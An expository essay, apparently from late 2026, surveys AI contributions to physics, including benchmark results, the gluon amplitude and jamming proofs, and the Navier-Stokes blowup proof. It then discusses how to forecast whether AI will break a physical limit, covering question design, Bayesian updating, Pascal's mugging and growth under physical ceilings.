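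*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the research process. Forty-two physicists turned their own completed research into 56 tasks. Each task starts with a brief like one a lab head might give at the start of a project. The agent then has ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper.

An attempt passes only if a program finds the numerical results correct and a second AI finds that the work meets every essential requirement on a list written by the physicist. You et al. tested 22 models in 26 configurations, giving each configuration three attempts at each of 56 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of its 168 attempts. It passed at least once on 45% of the tasks.

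Five models took both tests, with web access in the first:

| Model | Calculations solved (TheoPhysEval) | Project attempts passed (FrontierPhysics) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 4% |

One reason for the difference is the size of the tasks. The contributors reported more than 8,000 hours of work on the original projects, an average of over 140 hours each, compared with about a day for a TheoPhysEval problem.

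Stricter marking explains only part of the gap. Astra's numerical results were correct in 39% of its attempts, but only 23% passed once the other requirements were applied. Marking errors explain even less. Physicists reviewed all 168 attempts from an earlier run of Astra at a slightly lower setting and found nine that should have passed, which raised the pass rate from 15% to 20%.

Small errors can also add up over a long project. If a project needed 50 calculations and one mistake ruined it, an agent that got each calculation right 98% of the time would succeed only 36% of the time. But the main problems in the 143 attempts originally marked as failures were insufficiently rigorous reasoning (48% of attempts), poor intuition about what mattered (34%), and weak use of the literature (27%), rather than wrong calculations or gaps in knowledge. The percentages overlap because some attempts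 had several of these faults.

A common failure was circular checking, in which an agent tests its result with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption. For example, an agent whose simulation left out a flow of heat could easily "discover" an engine that beats the Carnot limit. If it checked the engine's efficiency with the same simulation, it would get the same wrong figure.

Scores on both tests have risen quickly. In September, Raju reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the TheoPhysEval problems collected by then. On FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5 passed 9.5% of its attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 27%. Low scores in November 2026 are thus poor evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2028. But even a perfect score would only show that agents can complete the kinds of projects that physicists have already finished.

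### A formula for gluons

In February 2026, AI contributed to a result that seems to break a rule. Gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, each have one of two spin orientations, called positive and negative helicity. Physicists calculate the probability of a gluon collision from a quantity called its amplitude. According to a standard textbook argument, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation if exactly one gluon has negative helicity. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amplitude isn't always zero.

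The textbook argument works by counting. Each of the n gluons has a polarization vector, and the formula for the amplitude multiplies each of these vectors by another vector. With a suitable choice of reference direction, the polarization vectors are all perpendicular, so multiplying any two of them gives zero. Each one therefore has to be multiplied by a momentum instead, but the simplest diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta, so the amplitude is zero.

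Choosing the reference direction involves dividing by a quantity that becomes zero when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way. The argument fails for that alignment, and the amplitude can be nonzero.

The physicists worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand, and the six-gluon expression had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula in about 12 hours. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

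This result extends what physicists can derive from the existing theory of gluons without contradicting it. Nobody can test it in a collider, because the alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. As with the stacked solar cells, an accepted restriction turned out to depend on an assumption that doesn't always hold.

Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) calls the result genuinely new but asks how far the method generalizes. The method has since worked for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). OpenAI quotes the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who had long suspected that computers could automate the search for simple formulas and thought this example especially well suited to AI. Other parts of physics may be less suited to AI.

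### Claude and the jamming problem

If someone keeps adding balls to a pool table, the balls eventually lock together in a disordered arrangement. Physicists call this jamming. Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* explains that two numbers, a and b, describe how the small gaps and the contact forces between the balls behave close to jamming. In 2014, Giorgio Parisi (who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics), Francesco Zamponi and colleagues calculated a as 0.29213 and b as 0.70787. The two numbers seemed to add to exactly 1, but nobody could derive this from the theory's equations.

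Claude did so in a conversation of 40 prompts, according to Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*. It first wrote a program to check the sum very precisely. For the proof, it multiplied one of the theory's equations by a well-chosen function and integrated the result, which gives

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K.

Here c is a third number from the theory, and D, N and K are integrals. Physicists already knew that D equals 2N, so the left side is zero. Since K is greater than zero, a + b must be 1. The hardest part was proving that K is greater than zero.

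Parisi and Zamponi found inconsistencies in an early version, and Claude corrected them. The two physicists took the equations of their model as given, so the proof applies known physics without changing it. The collaborators had suspected that explaining the sum would take entirely new physical concepts, but it took only mathematics. So a puzzle that experts have failed to solve for a decade isn't necessarily a sign of new physics.

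Zamponi told Live Science that a mathematician who specialized in such equations might have found the proof. In his next project with AI, on packing spheres at random, he has had to supply most of the ideas himself.

### Detectors that a program designed

AI has also designed experiments. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published gravitational-wave detector designs found by a search program. Current detectors split a laser beam, send the halves along two perpendicular arms and compare them when they return. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts. The program varied the lasers, mirrors and distances in a simulation and kept the changes that improved sensitivity.

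The best designs could survey up to 50 times the volume of space that a planned upgrade of the American LIGO detectors could. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, they would see up to about 3.7 times as far. Nobody has built one of these detectors, so the figures come from simulation.

An earlier design from the same line of work added a ring several kilometres long for the light to circulate in. The physicists needed months to work out that the ring reduces quantum noise through a principle Russian theorists had described decades earlier. The design still obeyed known laws, as one would expect from a simulation that contains only those laws.

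### Superconductors and fusion

Materials and energy researchers use AI in a similar way. In 2025 Jason Gibson and colleagues reported using machine learning to search more than 1.3 million candidate materials for superconductors. They found 741 that were predicted to be stable and to superconduct above 5 kelvin, and confirmed superconductivity in two previously unreported compounds. Such searches rely on calculations from ordinary quantum mechanics. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which experts evaluated how well language models understand high-temperature superconductivity, but designing a better superconductor takes much more than understanding the subject.

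In fusion, AI has mainly helped control the hot gas, or plasma. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained a neural network in a simulator to operate the 19 magnetic coils of a fusion machine in Lausanne. The network held the plasma in a range of chosen shapes. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used another network on a machine in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it. Better control could make fusion power practical sooner, but a fusion power station with turbines would still be subject to the Carnot limit, as a fission one is.

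### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, can break down. This sounds more like a violation of physics than any of the results above. The equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to each small parcel of fluid. Engineers use them to calculate airflow over wings and to forecast the weather.

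Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed at some point becomes infinite after a finite time. A simpler equation shows the difference. If a speed v grows in proportion to itself, it becomes enormous but is finite at every moment. If it grows in proportion to its own square and starts at 1, then

v = 1 / (1 − t).

The speed is 10 when t is 0.9 and 1,000 when t is 0.999, and it has no finite value when t is 1. Friction in a fluid tends to smooth out large differences in speed, which is why the question was so hard.

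OpenAI's proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth outside force. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, with a core that shrinks as it spins faster. The energy stays finite because less and less fluid moves at the highest speeds. For example, if the core's length, width and depth halve while its speed doubles, each kilogram has four times the kinetic energy. But the core contains only an eighth of the fluid, so its total energy halves.

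No real fluid could follow the equations to infinite speed. Suppose a vortex in water has a core 1 millimetre wide that moves at 1 metre per second, and its speed doubles whenever its width halves. By the time the core is 0.7 micrometres wide, it moves at about the speed of sound in water, 1,500 metres per second. The equations in the prize problem assume that the fluid can't be compressed, which is no longer a good approximation at that speed. To reach the speed of light, the core would have to shrink to about 3 picometres, which is far too small to hold even one water molecule, so it would not contain a fluid in the usual sense.

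The infinite speed is therefore a fault in an approximation, and the proof contradicts no law of nature. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac quotes Florian Schaefer of New York University, who says the equations have "a certain regime of validity". Justin Beroz, who runs a company specializing in turbulence, says the proof changes "not much" for engineers, but he would welcome better simulations. A new airliner can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and he estimates that about half of that time and money goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests.

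The force in the proof is also very unlike anything in nature. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that the blowup disappears without this force. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force, so OpenAI's proof answers the problem as written. Most experts care more about whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, and that question was still open when Howlett wrote.

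People had developed much of the method. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked for years on constructing forces that cause a blowup. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge then used their approach, with help from AI, to produce a blowup in a fluid without friction, and published the result a day before OpenAI's announcement. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into an OpenAI product. OpenAI said its researchers and agents hadn't seen the work, but it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

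### How far the pace of mathematics carries over

The Navier-Stokes proof was part of a surge of AI results in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during this surge. The most in any earlier year was four. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade, so AI is doing more than finding counterexamples to existing conjectures.

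Mathematicians can accept results this quickly partly because computers can check them. OpenAI's Millennium Prize effort used up to 10,000 agents at once and reached the Navier-Stokes proof in about 88 hours. It took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Physicists can work at a similar pace when an answer follows from equations they already accept, as with the gluons and the jammed spheres. But a proof in Lean can't show that the equations describe nature, and testing a new law usually requires a measurement.

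Some physicists expect AI to overtake them anyway. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that Matthew Schwartz of Harvard told young physicists in March that AI would keep getting better at physics, adding, "We will not." Calculation already provides evidence for this view. In October, a Turkish physicist told followers online that Claude had taken 10 hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said of the gluon result that conversations between physicists and AI can undoubtedly produce "fundamentally new knowledge".

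Others doubt that physics will follow mathematics so closely. Raju and his co-authors think that human experts still have to choose the direction of research. Kagan-Kans, after interviewing seven physicists, writes that physics depends on experiment and that its deepest questions are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help. Smidt (2026) notes in *Physics Is Different* that branches of physics differ in scale, equipment and standards of evidence, and that machine learning therefore spreads unevenly among them.

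These views are largely compatible. Schwartz's prediction is about ability, and an AI that became a better physicist than any human could still have to wait for a detector. Progress is therefore likely to be fastest in calculation and in designs that simulations can test reliably. It will probably be slower in materials, where somebody has to make each sample, and slowest in the search for new laws that only large experiments can test. The main uncertainty is how much AI can learn from existing measurements.

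### Whether AI has broken a physical limit

As of December 2026, no AI is confirmed to have broken an established physical limit. No AI result has shown a law of nature to be false, and no AI-designed device has exceeded a bound derived from assumptions that the device satisfies. The limits AI has broken are mathematical conjectures, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026.

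This record is only modest evidence about what AI will achieve in physics. Agents have been able to do research-level physics reliably for only months, and people have mostly given them tasks that assume the known laws. An agent that calculates with the theory of gluons, or improves a detector in a simulation, has no chance to discover that those laws are wrong.

A more direct test would have agents compare the predictions of known laws with decades of published measurements and report every mismatch. Most mismatches would probably come from faulty instruments or the agents' own errors, and the circular checking in FrontierPhysics suggests that agents would miss many of their own errors.

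## Estimating the probability that a limit falls soon

A probability is only useful if people can later agree on whether the event happened. "Will anyone beat the Carnot limit soon?" is too vague for that, because two honest people could read about the unsettled electrons in the Tokyo experiment and disagree about whether someone had already beaten the limit.

### Writing a question that somebody can settle

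On Manifold, a forecasting site, people bet play money on questions that anyone can write. One question, *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025?*, uses two vague terms, "major" and "AI". A user pointed out that if fitting a curve to data counts as AI, then AI is very likely to play some part in a discovery.

Forecasters did better with LK-99, the supposed room-temperature superconductor of 2023. The Manifold question *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* copied its criteria from another forecasting site, Metaculus. For a "yes", researchers at an independent institution had to make the material, show that it superconducts above 400 kelvin (127 °C), and publish in a peer-reviewed journal before 1 January 2025. The material's resistivity had to fall to 10⁻¹⁰ ohm-centimetres, about 17,000 times lower than copper's. Nobody met these criteria,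 so the answer was "no".

Even these criteria had weak points. One commenter noted that some peer-reviewed journals will publish almost anything. Good Judgment Open (2023) reduced that problem in its own LK-99 question by accepting only journals above a certain ranking score. The temperature threshold was also too strict for anyone interested in superconductors in general, because the answer would have been "no" even for a sample that superconducted at 350 kelvin, which would have been a major discovery.

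A question about energy also needs to specify which energy counts. Manifold's *Does "Graphene Energy Harvesting" work?* concerns a University of Arkansas circuit that supposedly gets useful work from ambient heat without any temperature difference. The question excludes energy that the makers put in during production. But the underlying paper's first author told a trader that the circuit relies on a capacitor that starts with exactly zero charge. Thermal motion then charges it, and a diode makes the charge build up in one direction for a while.

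If that works, the circuit uses up an orderly starting state, much as Maxwell's demon uses up blank memory, and someone has to restore that state before the next round. The criteria exclude stored energy but not stored order, and they set no minimum output. A tiny, one-time gain could therefore produce a "yes" without violating the second law of thermodynamics.

A better question about the second law might look like this:

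| Element | Vague version | Version that somebody can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | "The laws of thermodynamics" | A machine turns heat from surroundings at one temperature into electricity |
| Accounting boundary | None | A sealed box in a water bath whose temperature varies by less than 0.01 kelvin, with all sensors and computers inside |
| Measurement | "Breaks" | At least 200 megajoules of electricity per kilogram of box and contents, with nothing radioactive inside |
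| Replication | None | Two laboratories, independent of the inventors and of each other, publish their full data |
| Role of AI | "AI" | The inventors' first paper credits an AI system with the main idea |
| Date | "Soon" | Both laboratories publish by 31 December 2036 |

The 200 megajoules rule out a hidden battery or fuel tank, because even hydrogen holds only about 142 megajoules per kilogram. A one-kilogram machine producing 10 watts would pass after almost eight months. The limit on the bath's temperature rules out an ordinary heat engine, which would have to draw at least 300 kilowatts of heat through the box to produce 10 watts from a difference of 0.01 kelvin.

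### What forecasters have said about similar events

Most existing questions are about discoveries that would not break a physical law. In Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023), 417 forecasters gave LK-99 a 10% chance of passing its first independent test, which it failed. The forecast in Metaculus' *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023) ended at 0.1%.

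For superconductors in general, Metaculus' *When will room-temperature and -pressure superconductivity be achieved?* (2023) has shown a median date of February 2049. The middle half of the forecast spanned 2034 to 2075, so the forecasters were very unsure.

Two other questions concern new physics. Manifold traders have given a 14% chance to *Will a new fundamental physical force be discovered by January 1, 2040?*, which requires at least three research groups to replicate the evidence. Metaculus forecasters have given a 20% chance to *Will we discover clear evidence of proton decay by 2040?*. But neither discovery would by itself lift a limit on machines. Earlier experiments have ruled out all but very weak new forces at everyday scales. They also imply that at most about one proton a year decays in 30,000 tonnes of water, which is far too few to generate useful power.

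Such numbers deserve more trust on some subjects than on others. *Биткоин умрет, а мы сгорим от жары* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on science betting, compares markets with experts. Traders on Polymarket gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record, close to the 28% calculated by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. They also gave a 16% chance that somebody would use a quantum computer to extract the private key of an existing Bitcoin address by the end of 2027, a timeline the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered too optimistic.

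The difference isn't surprising, because anyone can check a climate model against monthly temperature data, while no such data exist for events that have never happened. Traders also have little incentive to correct the odds on long-dated questions. One who thinks the 14% for a new force should be 2% must wait until 2040 to collect a small profit in play money.

### Splitting the probability into four factors

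The probability that a limit falls because a physical law fails is easier to estimate step by step than all at once. The answer to the question about the machine in the water bath is "yes" only if the second law fails somewhere people can reach, AI finds the failure, somebody can use it in a machine, and the machine passes its tests before the deadline. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of "yes". The figures below are illustrative.

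| Factor | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| The second law fails under conditions people can reach | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| AI finds the failure by 2036 | 10% | 50% |
| Engineers can use it in a machine | 10% | 40% |
| The machine passes its tests in time | 10% | 50% |
| All four | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |

The two answers differ a millionfold. The first factor differs 10,000-fold between them, and the other three combined differ only 100-fold. Even if someone completely confident in AI set the last three factors to 100%, the generous answer would still be only 1 in 100. A forecaster should therefore spend most of their effort on the first factor, which depends on nature and on how well people have tested the law.

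Using the generous figure for that factor means treating the second law as one of a hundred equally well-supported laws, one of which fails under conditions that present equipment can reach. Most physicists would probably choose a much lower number, because the second law survived both quantum theory and relativity.

Multiplying factors can also give too low an estimate, because people tend to judge each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. If AI had just found a flaw in the second law of thermodynamics, it would be an extraordinary physicist, and governments would want a machine that exploited the flaw. The third and fourth factors should therefore be higher than they would seem today.

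With other kinds of limit, a different factor matters most. Disproving a conjectured limit such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis takes no machine, so the last two factors don't apply, which is one reason such limits can fall quickly. For a room-temperature superconductor, the first factor could be quite high, and the delays matter more. Traders on Manifold have given an 8% chance to *Will room-temperature and -pressure superconductivity be achieved before 2030?*, while forecasters on Metaculus have given 1% to *Will a room-temperature and ambient-pressure superconductor be used in a commercial application*, which has the same deadline. Together, these imply about a one-in-eight chance that a discovery by 2030 would also reach a product by then, though the forecasts come from different crowds and may have been made on different dates.

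### From discovery to device

History gives some guidance on the fourth factor. Suppose the discovery is equally likely to come at any time in a ten-year period. If the device then takes four years, it will be ready by the end of the period only if the discovery comes in the first six years, which has a probability of 60%. The last column assumes that AI cuts this delay to a quarter of its length.

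| Discovery or prediction | First practical device or use | Delay | Ready within the decade | With a quarter of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1895 | Medical images, 1896 | A few months | Over 95% | About 99% |
| Nuclear fission, 1938 | Chicago reactor, 1942 | 4 years | 60% | 90% |
| Giant magnetoresistance, 1988 | Hard-disk reading heads, 1997 | 9 years | 10% | 78% |
| Stimulated emission of light, 1917 | Laser, 1960 | 43 years | 0% | 0% |
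| Superconductivity, 1911 | Hospital scanners, about 1980 | About 70 years | 0% | 0% |

The averages are about one third at the historical pace and about one half with AI. Both are probably too high for a typical discovery, because the table contains only famous successes.

Physicists built a fission reactor quickly partly because they soon knew what it required. Splitting a nucleus releases neutrons that can split others, so they needed enough uranium and a material to slow the neutrons down. They also had a wartime government paying for the work. Even so, the Chicago reactor produced only half a watt on its first run, and no nuclear power station supplied a public grid until 1954.

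With superconductors, the main obstacle was materials. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes soon wanted to build powerful magnets from superconducting wire, but the metals available to him stopped superconducting in fairly weak magnetic fields. Around 1961, researchers finally showed that a compound of niobium and tin could carry large currents in strong fields. Engineers then had to turn this brittle compound into kilometres of wire. AI is good at searching for materials, so it might have found the compound decades earlier, but engineers would still have needed a factory to make the wire.

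Mukunda (2026) uses the atomic bomb to make a similar point in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, took 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80%. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

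If AI had done all the work of Los Alamos for nothing, the project would have cost 4% less. Mukunda's figures understate what intelligence could save, though, because engineers also had to think hard to design the plants, and cost isn't the same as time. For time, the arithmetic is simple. If thinking takes up a share s of the delay and AI makes it k times faster, the new delay is

(1 − s) + s/k

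of the old one. Reaching a quarter of the old delay therefore requires that thinking takes up more than three-quarters of it, however fast the AI is. That is plausible for the laser, which needed no large plant, but not for a power station.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

The cautious estimate of one in a billion looks precise, but a person who makes such an estimate could easily have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for that. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

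P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

An argument gives only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Ord and his co-authors consider a report that estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own figure.

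A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is a fair assumption about expert work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, which put the risk of disaster from strange matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

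After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected bound was lower, at less than 10⁻¹² a year. So finding a flaw in an argument that something is improbable doesn't make it probable.

Some estimates are much smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. We could take that number at face value only if the method of reasoning behind it went wrong less than once in 10⁴⁰ uses.

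For the machine in the water bath, suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind the cautious estimate is flawed, and that the generous estimate of 1 in 1,000 is right if so. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵.

One in 100,000 is 10,000 times the cautious estimate but still very small, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Raising the chance of a flaw to 10% gives 1 in 10,000. To reach 1%, a forecaster would need about a 10% chance of a flaw and a 10% chance that the machine then exists by 2036. Nothing supports the latter figure. Even if the case for the second law contained a mistake, AI would still have to find a real exception and somebody would still have to build the machine.

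Independent arguments reduce the allowance for error. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Measurements and the counting of molecular arrangements both support the second law, and these two lines of support are at least partly independent. The allowance hardly matters for ordinary forecasts. In one of the paper's examples, it raises a probability from 10% to 10.001%.

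### Updating on progress in AI

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence. If H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, then

new odds of H = old odds × P(E|H) / P(E|not H).

Let H be the claim that the second law fails within reach, and E the evidence that AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. AI was just as likely to find the algorithm behind that refutation whether or not the second law has an exception. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the first factor does not change.

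The second factor does change. Suppose a forecaster had given AI a 10% chance of finding an exception if one exists, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the year's results in mathematics are five times as likely in a world where AI can do this as in one where it can't, the odds rise to 5 to 9, or 36%. The cautious estimate then rises from 1 in a billion to 3.6 in a billion. Further good news about AI can raise the estimate to one in a million at most, because it can't exceed the first factor.

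Progress in AI can even lower the first factor. If AI systems searched every relevant data set, with a 50% chance of noticing an exception if one existed, and found none, a forecaster who started at 1 in 100 should move to about 1 in 200.

Replicated measurements would raise the probability much faster than any news about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a particular machine a one-in-a-million chance of violating the second law, and a laboratory then reports a surplus of energy. Assume a laboratory would report a surplus in 90% of tests if the violation is real, and in 1 of 1,000 tests if it isn't. The report is then 900 times as likely if the violation is real, so the probability rises to about 1 in 1,100. A second laboratory with the same result raises it to 45%, and a third to more than 99%.

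These jumps assume that the laboratories' mistakes are unrelated. OPERA twice measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and the two results agreed because the same loose optical fibre affected both.

### The record of AI forecasts

People have repeatedly underestimated AI, and a forecaster might take this as a reason to doubt a low probability here. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

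The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof in September 2026.

Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By August it had settled five, and four were wrong, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample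 of AI forecasts.

The underestimates mostly concerned how soon AI would do things that were clearly possible. Mathematics problems with known answers can be solved, and companies can always earn more revenue. Even the Millennium problem had to have an answer, whether or not people could find it. Nobody was forecasting whether nature allows something, so the errors provide little evidence about the first factor.

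They are a good reason to raise the second factor and, more cautiously, the fourth. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Like much of the economy, building and testing a new kind of machine depends on factories and suppliers, so it may also lag behind progress in mathematics. Even a forecaster who sets every factor except the first to 100% gets a probability of only one in a million from the cautious column.

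AI systems can now make such estimates too. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that they equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He considers it an open problem how well they do on other kinds, such as conditional questions about how likely one thing is if another happens. Three of the four factors are conditional questions, so an AI's estimates for them deserve less trust than its forecast for an election.

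### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

Some people may argue that the exact probability hardly matters, because a machine that ran on warm air would be so valuable that even a one-in-a-billion chance justifies a large investment. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic from the "Seventh Dimension". Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1, or 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

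The story doesn't change the probability, because the stakes should affect only what someone does about a forecast. A person who raises an estimate from one in a billion to 1% because the benefit would be large is confusing how much the outcome matters with how likely it is.

A funding decision should depend on how much the money changes the probability. Suppose the machine would be worth $100 trillion, and a $10 million grant would raise its chance of existing by one in a billion. The expected gain is $100,000, only 1% of the grant. An independent test of a machine that has already been built might cost $50,000 and be worth paying for, if only to protect investors from fraud.

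The mugger can reverse that calculation by promising more. One response is to make the probability fall as the promise grows. Pascal does this at first, finding a promise of 20,000 livres much less believable than one of 100. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a formal version, a "leverage penalty", which reduces the probability of any story in proportion to the number of people whose fate it makes depend on one person. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that it might also penalize stories probable enough to take seriously.

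Another reply is that the alternatives may have equally large and equally likely outcomes, which offset the promised one. Ord and colleagues considered whether their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answered that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Similarly, for every inventor who promises unlimited energy, another could promise as much for an incompatible design. Without evidence that favours one of them, the size of the promise is no reason to pay either.

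Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold goes too far, even though it would be simpler. As EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, people don't usually regard voting as a Pascal's mugging, though one vote rarely decides an election. Past elections give a reasonable idea of how small that chance is. The estimates for the machine in the water bath, by contrast, range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000, and multiplying them by an enormous prize gives an equally uncertain result.

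None of these replies settles the general puzzle. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a version without magic, in which everyday actions have a tiny but realistic chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Rejecting the Seventh Dimension as bad physics doesn't resolve that version.

The reply to the mugger also doesn't refute every warning with high stakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the comparison with Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to the danger of an AI catastrophe, because the probabilities people claim for such a catastrophe are "very far from tiny". A forecaster could, without contradiction, give a probability of one in 100,000 to a machine that violates the second law and several per cent to a disaster caused by AI that obeys it.

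## Using physical limits in an AI forecast

The laws of energy and entropy will very probably hold for the next decade, so a forecaster can treat the bounds derived from them as upper limits on how far AI could go. To estimate how fast AI will approach those limits, they also need to know how quickly people can build chip factories and power stations.

### How a ceiling bends a growth curve

The simplest equation for growth under a ceiling is the logistic equation,

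growth per year = r x (1 − x/K),

where x is the amount so far, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below it. When x is a millionth of K, the bracket equals 0.999999, and x grows almost exactly as if it had no ceiling. When x reaches half of K, its percentage growth has fallen by half. Over time, the curve looks like a stretched letter S.

A distant ceiling therefore hardly affects a forecast for the next few years, and an error in its height matters less than one might expect. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. That figure is rounded down from 11.25, the product of a 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in spending and a threefold gain from algorithms. At that pace, a ceiling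 ten times higher postpones the slowdown by only about a year.

### Forethought's estimate of the room left

In March 2025 Forethought published a rough research note by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill on how far AI could go before reaching effective physical limits, setting aside human constraints such as regulation. The table combines the note's estimates with recent growth rates from Genewein and colleagues and, for chips, with the 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency.

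| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Recent growth per year | Time to use it up at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 | 3-fold | 25 years |
| Better chips | About 6.5, rounded to 6 | 1.4-fold | 44 years |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | About 5 | 2.5-fold | 13 years |
| More chips, with all the Sun's output | About 14 | 2.5-fold | 35 years |

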